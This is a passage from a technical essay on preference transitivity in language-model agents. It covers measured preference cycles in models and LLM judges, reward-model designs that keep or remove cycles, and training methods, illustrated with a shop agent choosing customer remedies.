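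Adding rankings always improves a model's fit to the data it was trained on, so the researchers also held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. Its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and there was little or none for jokes and city populations.

Wasson and colleagues tested the same idea more directly and mostly rejected it. Only 13 of their 60 sets fit any mixture of rankings, compared with 36 that fit a single ranking at the looser threshold of 1/2. Their mixture model is also the more general of the two, because every mixture of Bradley–Terry models is a mixture of rankings. Adding random noise to each score and ranking the results can produce Bradley–Terry choices, and drawing all rankings equally often produces coin tosses. The 47 sets that failed Wasson and colleagues'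 test therefore can't fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models either.

Pooling probably explains much of the disagreement. Wasson and colleagues tested each presentation order separately, whereas the Bradley–Terry mixtures describe choices pooled over four wordings and both orders. Pooling can make choices look like a mixture when they aren't one under any single prompt. For example, Gemini failed the mixture test on all 12 sets but passed it on their average.

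On the other hand, Wasson and colleagues' mixture test allows almost no error, and a decisive model can fail it by a very small margin. Any mixture of rankings that chooses X over Y and Y over Z with probability 0.999 each must choose X over Z with probability at least 0.998. A model with the same first two probabilities that chooses X over Z with probability 0.99 fails, although few users would notice. GPT-5.2 passed the 0.9 test on six sets but the mixture test on only five.

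Another reason to doubt that a model switches rankings when it answers immediately is that the only random step is drawing the answer itself, so there is no earlier step at which the model could draw a ranking. Qwen 2.5 14B doesn't reason before answering, yet its choices about half-lives had an effective number of 4.48 rankings. These rankings must reflect differences between prompts, or quirks in particular comparisons that extra rankings happen to fit. A model that reasons first could literally switch rankings, because random words early in its reasoning can steer it toward different considerations.

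If a model's ranking depends on the prompt's wording, a designer can remove that source of violations by keeping the wording constant. But a model that draws a new ranking each time it reasons will vary its choices even when the prompt stays the same.

### Judging and choosing

Developers often use language models as judges, which read two answers to a question and pick the better one. Judges produce cycles too. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that these cycles make rankings of chatbots depend on which chatbot is the baseline. Suppose a judge prefers chatbot A's answers to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. If B is the baseline, A looks better than C, although the judge prefers C's answers when it compares the two directly.

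Evidence about models' judgments doesn't easily carry over to their choices between outcomes, because judgments often have correct answers. City populations, for example, can't form a cycle, so a model that knows them will compare cities transitively even if it has no orderly preferences. The contrast is clearest in Qwen 3.6 35B, whose average shortfall from the strong condition exceeded noise by only 0.02 percentage points when it compared populations, but by 8.6 points when it chose whom to sacrifice.

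A model may judge facts inconsistently because it is confused about particular items. In the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, the ranking with the most weight puts Denver 41st in size out of 50 cities, but two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third, almost level with New York. Better knowledge of Denver would fix this. It is less clear what a model would have to learn to stop choosing in a cycle among an athlete, an executive and an old woman.

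### Whether larger models are more transitive

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that preference cycles become rarer as language models grow. If this trend continues, designers may need to do little about cycles in the most capable agents. But cycles can become rarer for more than one reason.

Larger models may simply be more decisive. When an auditor asks each question once, a Bradley–Terry agent that chooses the better of two neighboring options 95% of the time shows cycles in about 0.5% of triples, while one that does so 75% of the time shows them in about 11%. Both agents have the same ranking, so a lower rate of sampled cycles can reflect less noise rather than more coherent preferences. But decisiveness is part of what a designer wants for Behavioral Transitivity, since the condition applies only to choices the model makes reliably.

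Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each option a score, adds independent random noise to the scores for every choice, and picks the option with the higher total. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* objects that such models treat every inconsistency as noise around one ranking. However, its test rules out only noise that has the same distribution for every option. Mazeika and colleagues let some options have noisier scores than others, so their model can produce choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity. Such violations don't refute the model unless they include cycles. The objection also doesn't affect the finding that cycles become rarer, because one can count cycles without fitting scores.

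Results from the same seven models give the trend some support. The table shows by how many percentage points the average shortfall from the strong condition exceeded noise, with wording and order held fixed.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Jokes | Whom to sacrifice | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 7 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
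| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 35 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 |

The smallest model has the largest violations of transitivity on all three tasks. The violations mostly shrink as models get larger for jokes and populations, but on moral dilemmas the largest model does about as badly as one a third its size. The seven models come from different companies and were released at different times, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of newer training methods.

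Comparisons within one model family avoid part of this problem, but there are few of them. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, Qwen 3 14B was more transitive than Qwen 3 8B under all three wordings of the question. Llama 3.1 70B was more transitive than Llama 3.1 8B under two of the wordings, but under the third it scored 0.963 and the smaller model scored 1.000.

### Models that reason before answering

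*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of language models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied these axioms more often than models that didn't. The overall score combines all four axioms, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more transitive choices.

With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 4B almost always chose whichever of a gamble and a sure payment had the higher expected value. An agent that always does this is transitive, so the model's choices between gambles were probably mostly transitive too. No comparable formula exists for deciding whom a car should sacrifice. DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3, which both reason before answering, had large violations of transitivity on that task.

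Asking an ordinary model to explain itself before it chooses can make some inconsistencies worse. When Buchanan and Foster did this with four small models, all four became more biased toward one position in the list, and in one model the bias also changed direction.

None of these measurements include the strongest models of late 2026. The newest systems tested include GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Qwen 3.6, and the first two answered without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues' method needs access to token probabilities, so it excluded Claude, and it can't capture a choice that a model makes only after reasoning. Testing newer models at a high threshold would take more work, because an auditor would have to sample complete answers. At 200 samples per pair, the 21 pairs in a set of seven options would take 4,200 answers.

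## Ways to train transitive choices

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent directly for Behavioral Transitivity. Thornley and his coauthors have tested a training method for a different condition. The nearest experiments, including those from 2025 and 2026, trained language models to judge which of two texts is better, or trained classifiers to compare sentences. Designers can still draw several methods from these experiments, with very different guarantees.

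### Rewarding outcomes

The simplest method is to give each outcome a fixed reward that doesn't depend on the other options. Suppose a shop gives its agent a reward of 3 for a refund, 2 for a lamp and 1 for credit. The policy with the highest expected reward always picks the remedy with the higher number, so its choices are transitive. The shop needs only one number per remedy and never has to check sets of three remedies for cycles during training.

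This guarantee comes from the form of the reward. Suppose the shop instead rewards particular choices, giving 1 for choosing a refund over a lamp, a lamp over credit, or credit over a refund, and 0 for the opposite choices. An agent that chooses in this cycle earns 1 every time. If the three pairs are equally common, an agent that follows a ranking earns at most 2/3 on average, because any ranking agrees with at most two of the three rewarded choices. Training on this reward would turn a transitive agent into a cyclic one.

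The shop could produce such a reward by accident. If the reward is the customer's satisfaction rating, and customers are angrier about credit when a lamp was in stock, the reward for credit depends on what else the shop could have offered. Reinforcement learning allows this because the reward can depend on the state, which includes the remedies on offer.

A reward that depends only on the outcome guarantees transitive choices only at the optimum. Suppose the agent learns each pair separately and chooses X over Y with probability p. In the most basic form of reinforcement learning, each round of practice changes the log-odds of choosing X, on average, in proportion to p(1 − p) × (r(X) − r(Y)), where r is the reward. The reward gap between a refund and credit is the sum of the other two gaps. So if all three choices start at 50% and come up equally often, the agent learns to choose a refund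 over credit fastest, and it is transitive throughout training. But if that pair rarely comes up, the agent may still choose almost at random between a refund and credit when the other two choices have passed 95%. If training stops then, the agent lacks the preference for a refund over credit that its other two preferences imply.

The factor p(1 − p) also makes firm habits slow to change. An agent that starts out choosing credit over a refund 99.9% of the time rarely tries the refund, and it learns about 250 times more slowly than one that starts out choosing each half the time.

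A further obstacle for language models is that the standard training method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model departs from its original behavior, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes. If β is the strength of the penalty and r is the reward, the best policy multiplies the original odds of choosing X over Y by e^((r(X) − r(Y))/β). Suppose the original model chose credit over a refund 95% of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1, and a refund now earns 2β more reward. The odds fall to about 2.6 to 1, so the trained model still chooses credit 72% of the time. If the original model split evenly on the other two pairs and each now has a reward gap of β, the trained model chooses a refund over a lamp and a lamp over credit 73% of the time each, so its majority choices form a cycle. The shop would need a gap of about 5.9β to make the model choose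 a refund over credit 95% of the time.

Thornley points out that an agent that reaches the optimum by choosing deterministically also has complete preferences, so this method doesn't suit a designer who wants gaps in the agent's preferences.

### Scoring each option separately

A designer can also build transitivity into the network. *A Modification of Backpropagation Enables Neural Networks to Learn Preferences* (Ceberio and Kreinovich, 2016) proposed this for programs that learn a person's preferences from recorded choices. If a network is trained only to predict which of two options the person will choose, nothing keeps its predictions for different pairs consistent with each other. Ceberio and Kreinovich expect such a network to learn more slowly, because it passes through cyclic patterns during training, and it may still have cycles at the end.

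One way to train transitive choices is to train a network to give each option x a score f(x), and to predict that a person will choose whichever of two options has the higher score. These predictions are transitive whatever the network's parameters are.

For each recorded choice of x over y, the training program checks whether f(x) exceeds f(y) by at least a margin δ. If it doesn't, the program changes each parameter slightly to increase f(x) − f(y). In the simplest version, the score f is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as a remedy's cost and speed, and each correction adds a small multiple of x − y to the weights. If the person's choices form a cycle, no scores can fit all of them and the corrections never end. Ceberio and Kreinovich therefore recommend stopping when a full pass through the data leaves the parameters almost unchanged.

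They include the margin because people may not notice small differences, as with Luce's cups of coffee.

Most *reward models* for language models already score each answer separately. These are networks trained on people's comparisons of answers, and their scores can serve as rewards. Some developers instead use networks that read two answers together. Zhang and colleagues note that these networks can represent cycles, and that their outputs depend on the order of the answers even if the developers shuffled the order in training. They are also slow when there are many answers, because comparing every pair of 100 answers takes 4,950 runs of the network, while scoring each one separately takes 100.

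A language model agent normally reads all its options together because they are in its prompt. To guarantee transitivity, the shop would have to show the model one remedy at a time, store each score, and have ordinary software pick the remedy with the highest score. If the model reasoned afresh to score the remedies for each comparison, randomness in the reasoning could bring back cycles. The guarantee would cover only the choice among the listed remedies, not how the agent draws up the list or what it writes to the customer. Because the scores depend on the complaint, choices for three customers with different complaints could still form a cycle.

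### Adding the implied choices to the data

A designer who trains an agent on examples of choices can add the choices that transitivity implies. Whenever the examples contain X over Y and Y over Z, she adds X over Z, and she repeats this until nothing new appears. For a ranking of ten options, this expands nine comparisons between neighbors to 45. The network may not learn all its examples, so this doesn't guarantee that its choices will be transitive, but it shows the network implied choices that it might otherwise miss.

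The procedure backfires if the examples contain a cycle. Suppose the nine comparisons are correct, but a tenth mistakenly puts the last option above the first. A chain then leads from every option to every other, so the designer adds both orders of all 45 pairs, and the examples no longer contain any information about the ranking.

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore cleaned the data before training. They took 14,800 human comparisons of summaries and reversed 10% of them at random to imitate careless labeling. They scored each summary by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. They then ranked the summaries of each text by score and replaced the noisy comparisons with all 30,900 that the rankings implied. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either the noisy or the repaired data and measured how often the model's preferences among five randomly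 chosen items contained no cycle. They also ran the experiment on search results, where the model judges which document is more relevant to a query.

| Sets of five without a cycle | Before training | Trained on noisy data | Trained on repaired data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 81.1% | 91.9% | 95.4% |
| Summaries, with equal amounts of noisy and repaired data | 84.7% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Search results | 74.2% | 86.7% | 91.3% |

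Choosing by coin toss would leave about 12% of the sets without a cycle. Most of the improvement came from training on comparisons at all, even noisy ones, and repairing the data added another 3.5 to 4.6 points. The second row shows that the larger amount of repaired data doesn't explain this further gain. Scores vary between measurements (the same untrained model scored 81.1% once and 84.7% another time), but the repaired data did better every time. Training on the full repaired data instead of the noisy data hardly affected the model's agreement with human judgments of the summaries, which was 70.1% compared with 70.3%. With equal amounts of data, agreement fell from 71.3% with the noisy data to 69.1% with the repaired data.

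The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of correcting wrong labels from the benefit of adding implied choices, because Liu and colleagues didn't train a model on the original comparisons, which contained few cycles. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a report on a Russian-language model, provides some evidence about the added choices. When its developers removed the implied comparisons from a reward model's training data, the reward model did worse on every measure. It did slightly better when they added more implied comparisons than a first round of inference had supplied. But they measured how well the reward model recognized good answers, not how transitive it was.

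It is also unclear whether the gains would hold in an agent that reasons before choosing. The fine-tuned models answered with a single letter. On a different collection of summaries, asking the original Llama 3 8B to reason before answering reduced its share of sets without a cycle from 91.0% to 65.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may apply different standards to different comparisons when it reasons.

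One can also delete comparisons instead of adding them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare 14 language models' answers to the same questions. They had it judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. They then looked for groups of answers connected by loops, ranked the answers in each group by wins, and deleted the verdicts that didn't fit the ranking, about 20% of the total. When they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, on the remaining verdicts, an average of 50.5% of the test answers were in such groups, compared with 64.3% when they trained it on all the verdicts. Deleting a random 20% made little difference.

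These rates look much worse than those of Liu and colleagues, but they come from a much stricter measure. Suppose a judge ties A with B and B with C, but puts A above C. Yu and colleagues count all three answers as part of a loop. Behavioral Transitivity allows this pattern, because the judge has settled only one of the pairs. The filtering clearly made the judge more consistent, but the figures don't show how often the judge violated Behavioral Transitivity before or after.

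### Penalizing violations

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it performs. A designer can add a term to the loss that is positive whenever the network violates transitivity. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, developed such terms for classifiers that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. If sentence P implies H, and H implies Z, then P must imply Z. They multiply the probabilities that the network gives to the first two implications, and penalize the network if it gives the third a probability lower than the product.

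For preferences, the same formula is

penalty = max(0, log p(X, Y) + log p(Y, Z) − log p(X, Z)),

where p(X, Y) is the probability that the agent chooses X over Y. Suppose the agent chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 80% of the time and X over Z 60% of the time. The penalty is log(0.9 × 0.8 / 0.6) = log 1.2, or about 0.18, and it disappears once p(X, Z) reaches 0.72. Nobody has to know which option is best to calculate it, so a designer can apply it to pairs that nobody has labeled.

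A penalty of zero doesn't ensure Behavioral Transitivity at a realistic threshold such as 0.95. If p(X, Y) and p(Y, Z) are both 0.95, the penalty is zero once p(X, Z) reaches 0.9025, which is below the threshold. A designer could fix this by replacing the product with the smaller of the two probabilities and applying the penalty only where both are at least 1/2. A penalty of zero on every triple is then equivalent to moderate stochastic transitivity, which guarantees Behavioral Transitivity at every threshold from 1/2 upward.

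Neither version penalizes indecision. If the agent tosses a coin for every pair, the probabilities of choosing X over Y and Y over Z are both 0.5. Their product is 0.25 and their minimum is 0.5, and neither exceeds the 0.5 probability of choosing X over Z. Li and colleagues report the same problem in their classifiers, where the losses can push every answer to "neutral" if there are no labeled examples.

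The formula doesn't obviously push the agent toward indecision when its preferences start out firm. In the example with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, if each pair's log-odds can change independently, a small step that reduces the penalty raises the log-odds of X over Z four times as much as it lowers the log-odds of X over Y. But in a real network the pairs share parameters, and a change that makes the network less decisive overall will also reduce the penalty.

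Something like this may have happened when Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on labeled sentence pairs and 100,000 unlabeled triples of photo captions. The share of test triples that violated a transitivity rule fell from 4.5% to 0.6%, and the share among triples where a rule applied fell from 15.2% to 4.2%. The model was about as accurate as before. Much of the improvement came from another penalty, for violating symmetry, the rule that if P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. That penalty alone reduced the two figures to 1.3% and 6.3%.

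Violations of the rule most like transitivity of preference fell from 0.7% to 0.2% of all triples, almost entirely because the network predicted fewer chains of implication. When it classified P as implying H and H as implying Z, it failed to classify P as implying Z 16.0% of the time before the extra training and 15.1% after. Its share of neutral answers rose from about 60% to 84%. Li and colleagues argue, plausibly, that neutral is usually the right answer for randomly matched captions. But an agent that reduced its violations in this way would lose preferences that its designer may have wanted.

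### Fitting a ranking afterwards

A designer can also correct a trained agent's choices without retraining it. She records which option the agent chooses from each pair, fits a single ranking to the results, and has ordinary software choose according to the ranking. The corrected choices are transitive, but only among the options she recorded.

The ranking has to override some of the agent's preferences, and it isn't always clear which. If the agent chooses a refund over a lamp 99% of the time, a lamp over credit 97% of the time and credit over a refund 60% of the time, the obvious repair is to reverse the last choice. If all three rates are 99%, there is no good reason to reverse one choice rather than another. The Bradley–Terry model then gives all three options the same score, which removes the cycle but also erases all three preferences.

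A crude ranking method can lose information from consistent choices. Suppose the records contain only A over B, B over C and C over D. B and C each have one win and one loss, so they have the same win–loss rate even though B beat C. Liu and colleagues discuss this example. When they repaired their data with Bradley–Terry scores instead of win–loss rates, 98.6% of sets had no cycle, compared with 97.5%.

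This method requires many answers when the list of options is long. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, and at 200 samples per pair the designer needs 990,000 answers. The same options form 161,700 triples, so a designer who uses a penalty will probably apply it to a random sample, which can easily miss an isolated mistake. Suppose the agent's choices fit a ranking of the hundred options, except that it chooses the last over the first. This mistake shows up only in the 98 triples that contain both options, and a sample of 1,000 triples has about a 55% chance of missing them all. A designer who attaches a reward or a score to each option needs only 100 numbers, so those methods seem better for long lists.

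### When the feedback is cyclic

Sometimes the comparisons that developers train on contain real cycles, and forcing a single ranking on them discards information. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) argues that such cycles are common when language models judge answers on several criteria, and that a reward model with a single ordering can't handle this feedback robustly.

Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cyclic preferences. One of them ranks following instructions above honesty, honesty above helpfulness, and helpfulness above following instructions. A Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the comparisons correctly, depending on the dataset. Better training could hardly have helped, since any ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle wrong. Their *general preference model* predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four datasets.

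A general preference model gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers per answer, the log-odds of (v₁, v₂) over (w₁, w₂) are v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. If the answers are points on a circle centered at the origin, each point beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, so three evenly spaced points form a cycle. If the second number is the same for every answer, the log-odds depend only on the difference between the first numbers, and the model becomes Bradley–Terry. With enough numbers per answer, a general preference model can represent any pattern of pairwise log-odds. It is in effect a learnable version of Fishburn's φ, and the network still has to read each answer only once.

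In May 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, pointed out a weakness in this design. Suppose a fourth answer is better than all three in a cycle. With two numbers per answer, the model can't represent this, because all the points that a given point beats lie within half a circle, and three points within half a circle can't form a cycle. More numbers help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length of list, some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. Their *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model* therefore adds an ordinary score:

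log-odds of X over Y = r(X) − r(Y) + c(X, Y),

where r is the score and c is a cyclic term of the kind that Zhang and colleagues use.

An example shows how to separate the two parts. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 1 for A over C. Each option's score is its average log-odds against all three options, counting 0 against itself, so A scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores −1. The differences between these scores give log-odds of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Subtracting these from the original log-odds leaves 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A, which is a pure cycle. Keeping only the scores raises the rate of choosing A over C from 73% to 88% and lowers the other two rates from 88% to 73%.

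Huang and colleagues tested the hybrid on artificial data with one dominant answer and a cycle among three others. It learned to recognize the dominant answer faster than a general preference model with four numbers per answer, and ended up more accurate. They also trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly requires picking the best of four answers.

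| Underlying language model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid's advantage is about one percentage point, no more than the effect of some minor design choices. For example, the Llama hybrid scored 71.25% without one of its normalization steps. The cyclic term also wasn't purely cyclic in practice, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have captured some transitive preferences. A benchmark about picking the best answer is also a poor test of whether a model has learned cycles.

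Developers can't use a general preference model as a simple reward, because the value of an answer depends on what it is compared with. They instead look for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy, much like Fishburn's unbeaten lottery. Huang and colleagues introduce the cyclic term gradually. In round t of training, the score has weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term has weight 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic term's weight rises from 0 in the first round to 0.42 in the third. With Gemma 2B as the preference model, the resulting language model had a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. Training without the gradual schedule reached 40.9% on Arena-Hard with Bradley–Terry scores and 42.1% with the general preference model.

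Adjusting for length matters because language models trained with general preference models tend to write longer answers. In the final round of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, these language models usually won more comparisons than those trained with Bradley–Terry scores. After the adjustment, they did worse in all four settings.

If the judges give separate verdicts on several criteria, an unbeaten policy may not exist, because von Neumann's minimax theorem no longer applies. *Back to Blackwell* proposes a replacement, the *Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner*, which remains well defined when the preferences on those criteria are intransitive.

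An agent trained with a preference model that preserves cycles won't necessarily choose in cycles. If three remedies form a balanced cycle and all are on offer, the unbeaten policy gives each a third of the time. But if the shop used the same model to reward choices between two remedies, it would reward every step of the cycle, and the agent would learn to choose in a cycle. A designer who wants transitive choices from cyclic feedback therefore has to impose a ranking at some stage. She can still use a general preference model to find the cycles first, then decide herself which remedy should rank higher instead of leaving that to the fitting method.

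## Whether trained transitivity extends to untrained options

The shop can't show its agent every choice it will face, partly because the shop may add another remedy next month. If the agent has learned only the choices in its training examples, it may violate Behavioral Transitivity the first time it faces a new pair.

Psychologists test for this with a task called *transitive inference*, which they have given to children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. In a common version, the experimenter ranks seven items from A to G. During training, the learner sees only the six neighboring pairs and earns a reward for choosing A over B, B over C, and so on down to F over G. The experimenter then tests the other fifteen pairs.

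Nine of the fifteen untrained pairs contain A or G. A always won in training and G always lost, so a learner that has noticed only this will get all nine right. If it guesses on the other six, it will average 12 out of 15, or 80%, without having learned the ranking. The review *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (2023) describes the same problem with children. A child who hears that Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol can pick Alice over Carol without thinking about Betty, because Alice was only ever described as taller.

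The informative pairs are B–D, B–E, B–F, C–E, C–F and D–F. B, C, D, E and F each won one of their two trained pairs and lost the other, so an agent can't choose between them by counting wins.

### Adding up or memorizing

*A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) shows when a learner extends transitivity to pairs it wasn't trained on. Suppose a network produces a positive number when it chooses the first item of a pair and a negative number when it chooses the second. If it represents a pair as the sum of its two items, its output is a difference between two scores, r(X) − r(Y). Training it to choose B over C and C over D makes r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(D) positive. Their sum, r(B) − r(D), must then also be positive, so the network chooses B over D without having seen that pair. A network that scores options separately has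 this property by design.

A network can instead represent each pair separately, like an entry in a lookup table. It can then learn perfectly to prefer B to C and C to D without learning anything about how B compares with D.

Most networks fall between pure sums, which have a *conjunctivity factor* α of 0, and pure lookup, which has an α of 1. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) gives a value of about 0.15 for a common type of network with one hidden layer. Such a network could fit the six trained choices with item scores, memories of particular pairs, or a mixture. Many training methods favor the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters. That solution relies partly on scores, because an item's score helps fit every pair that contains the item, while a memory helps fit only one pair.

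Cheng and Lippl restate the formula for these scores. With seven items, α = 0.15 and no extra penalty on large parameters, the scores from A to G are 1.20, 0.62, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.62 and −1.20. The network's output for every trained pair is exactly 1, because its memory of the pair adds whatever the difference between the scores lacks. It has no memories of untrained pairs, so its outputs for them are just the differences between scores. The last column below assumes that the log-odds of a choice are proportional to the output, and that the network gets each trained pair right 95% of the time.

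| Untrained choice | Output | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| C over E | 0.53 | 83% |
| B over D, D over F | 0.62 | 86% |
| B over E, C over F | 0.89 | 93% |
| B over F | 1.24 | 97% |

This network would pass a psychologist's test, since it does much better than chance on all six pairs. But it violates Behavioral Transitivity at a threshold of 0.95, because it chooses C over D and D over E 95% of the time but C over E only 83% of the time. The designer would have to train the neighboring choices to about 99.6% to raise that last figure to 95%. The network does better with items far apart in the ranking than with items close together, as animals usually do.

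With more conjunctive representations, the untrained preferences nearly vanish. At α = 0.9, the output for C over E is about 0.0003. It still has the right sign, but a tiny amount of noise would overwhelm it.

These results assume that the network's representations stay fixed while it learns to use them. Changing representations substantially during training improves generalization on many tasks, but Lippl and colleagues found that networks trained this way generalized poorly on transitive inference. Yet *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (2024) reports networks that generalized perfectly, using several different internal methods. So the theory gives a reason to expect transitivity, but a designer still has to test the particular network.

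### Learning in the weights and learning from the prompt

A language model can learn a ranking during training, which stores it in the model's weights, or get it from the prompt. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The items were seven images of handwritten characters.

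In the weights condition, the ranking stayed the same throughout training and the prompt contained nothing useful. The network trained only on neighboring pairs, but it did better than chance on pairs at every distance.

In the prompt condition, every training example had a new ranking. The prompt listed all six neighboring comparisons in both orders, and the question was always about one of them. The network learned to find the matching comparison and copy its answer. This worked well in training, but the network showed no transitive inference on the six informative pairs and beat chance only when a pair contained an end item.

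The same kind of network could learn transitive inference from the prompt if its training questions included pairs that weren't neighbors. It also did so without any training on rankings, after Geerts and colleagues trained it to infer hidden linear rules from examples in the prompt. This gives designers a reason to include choices between non-neighboring options in the training data, even if the agent already gets every neighboring choice right.

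The results for learning in the weights also hold for real language models, at least small ones. Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters to predict which of two sports teams would win. They trained the models on neighboring pairs from a ranking of nine teams, some with invented names, and scored inner and end teams separately. When they retrained the whole model or only its output layer, the models generally beat chance on untrained pairs of inner teams. *Low-rank adaptation*, a method that needs less computation and restricts how the weights can change, produced smaller gains. The models were predicting games rather than expressing preferences, so the results show that fine-tuning can extend a ranking but don't show that an agent will act on it.

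### One exception can disturb other choices

Cheng and Lippl also added one exception to the training data. They used nine items, A to I, and trained on all the neighboring pairs and on F over D. This creates a loop, because D beats E and E beats F. They wanted the model to memorize the exception and still choose any of A, B and C over any of G, H and I.

The models were fairly reliable within each of those groups, for example on A and C. They were much less reliable across the loop, where some chose the lower-ranked item more than half the time. The theory predicts this, and predicts that C against G is the hardest case. Keeping a model's parameters small pulls the scores on each side of the loop toward zero, so C's score falls, G's rises, and G can end up scored above C. Such errors become more likely with a stronger penalty on changing the weights, which developers may use to stop a model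 from forgetting its earlier training.

Suppose the shop deliberately trains its agent to make one cyclic choice because customers like it. An auditor can easily exclude the affected triples, but the training may affect more than those triples and could reverse the agent's choices among unrelated remedies.

### Whether transitivity is simple for a network

To support the claim that simple conditions are trainable, Thornley cites research on neural networks' bias toward simple functions. Nakkiran and colleagues, in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), found that networks first learn something close to a linear rule and add complexity later. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) gave networks random parameters and recorded which function of seven on–off inputs each one computed. Functions whose table of outputs compresses well appeared far more often than complicated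 ones.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pictures of digits to photographs, so that either half was enough to classify the whole image. The trained networks relied on the digits and ignored the photographs.

All three studies concern the complexity of a function from inputs to outputs. Transitivity is a property of some functions, not a function itself, and it relates three choices that a network normally receives in separate examples.

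Simplicity favors rankings over arbitrary lists of choices. A ranking of a hundred options takes about 525 bits to write down, compared with 4,950 for an arbitrary choice from each pair. But a cyclic rule can be short too. For example, if seven remedies are arranged in a circle, an agent could always choose whichever of two is at most three places clockwise from the other. This rule settles every pair but produces many cycles. The rule "take the first option listed" doesn't rank the options at all, and it is shorter than any ranking.

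A bias toward simplicity produces transitive choices when a ranking is the simplest rule that fits the training data, given how the network represents the options. This seems to have been true in Geerts and colleagues' weights condition. In the prompt condition, copying was good enough, and the network learned to copy instead. Thornley's premise is plausible for a fixed set of options the agent has learned to rank, but much less plausible for options it first sees in a prompt.

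### New options

Suppose the shop adds a repair voucher to its seven existing remedies. If the agent judges remedies by features such as cost and speed, it may give the voucher a sensible score at once. Otherwise it needs some comparisons. If the agent is transitive and has a strict ranking, three are enough to place the voucher, since an auditor can start with the middle remedy and halve the remaining range each time. Transitivity then determines the other four comparisons, so they are a good test of whether it has extended to the voucher.

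Some networks can join two rankings after learning one comparison that links them. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (2023) describes networks that keep adjusting some of their connections as they run. These networks learned the order of A to D, then of E to H, and then that D ranks over E, after which they could compare items across the two lists. But they had been trained on thousands of earlier rankings, in episodes that ended with tests on all pairs, so their training had directly rewarded transitive inference.

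A language model may use different methods to compare familiar and new options. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, tested 18 language models on familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and on invented ones given in the prompt, such as people by height. Fifteen of the models were more accurate when two items were farther apart in a familiar ordering, but less accurate when they were farther apart in an invented one. This suggests that the models compare stored ranks when they have them, and otherwise reason from one item to the next, with a chance of error at each step.

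Russin and colleagues then altered the internals of one of these models, Qwen3-32B. Erasing the internal direction that encodes rank damaged its familiar comparisons but not its step-by-step reasoning. Disabling 32 of the components that read the prompt damaged the reasoning but not the familiar comparisons. An agent that has learned to rank the shop's current remedies may therefore be no better at ordering new remedies introduced in a prompt, and an auditor should test it on both kinds.

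In small transformers trained on 100 rankings of the same items, spreading the training more evenly over the rankings improved inference about new items but weakened memory for the familiar rankings. Over a wide middle range of evenness, the networks did well on both.

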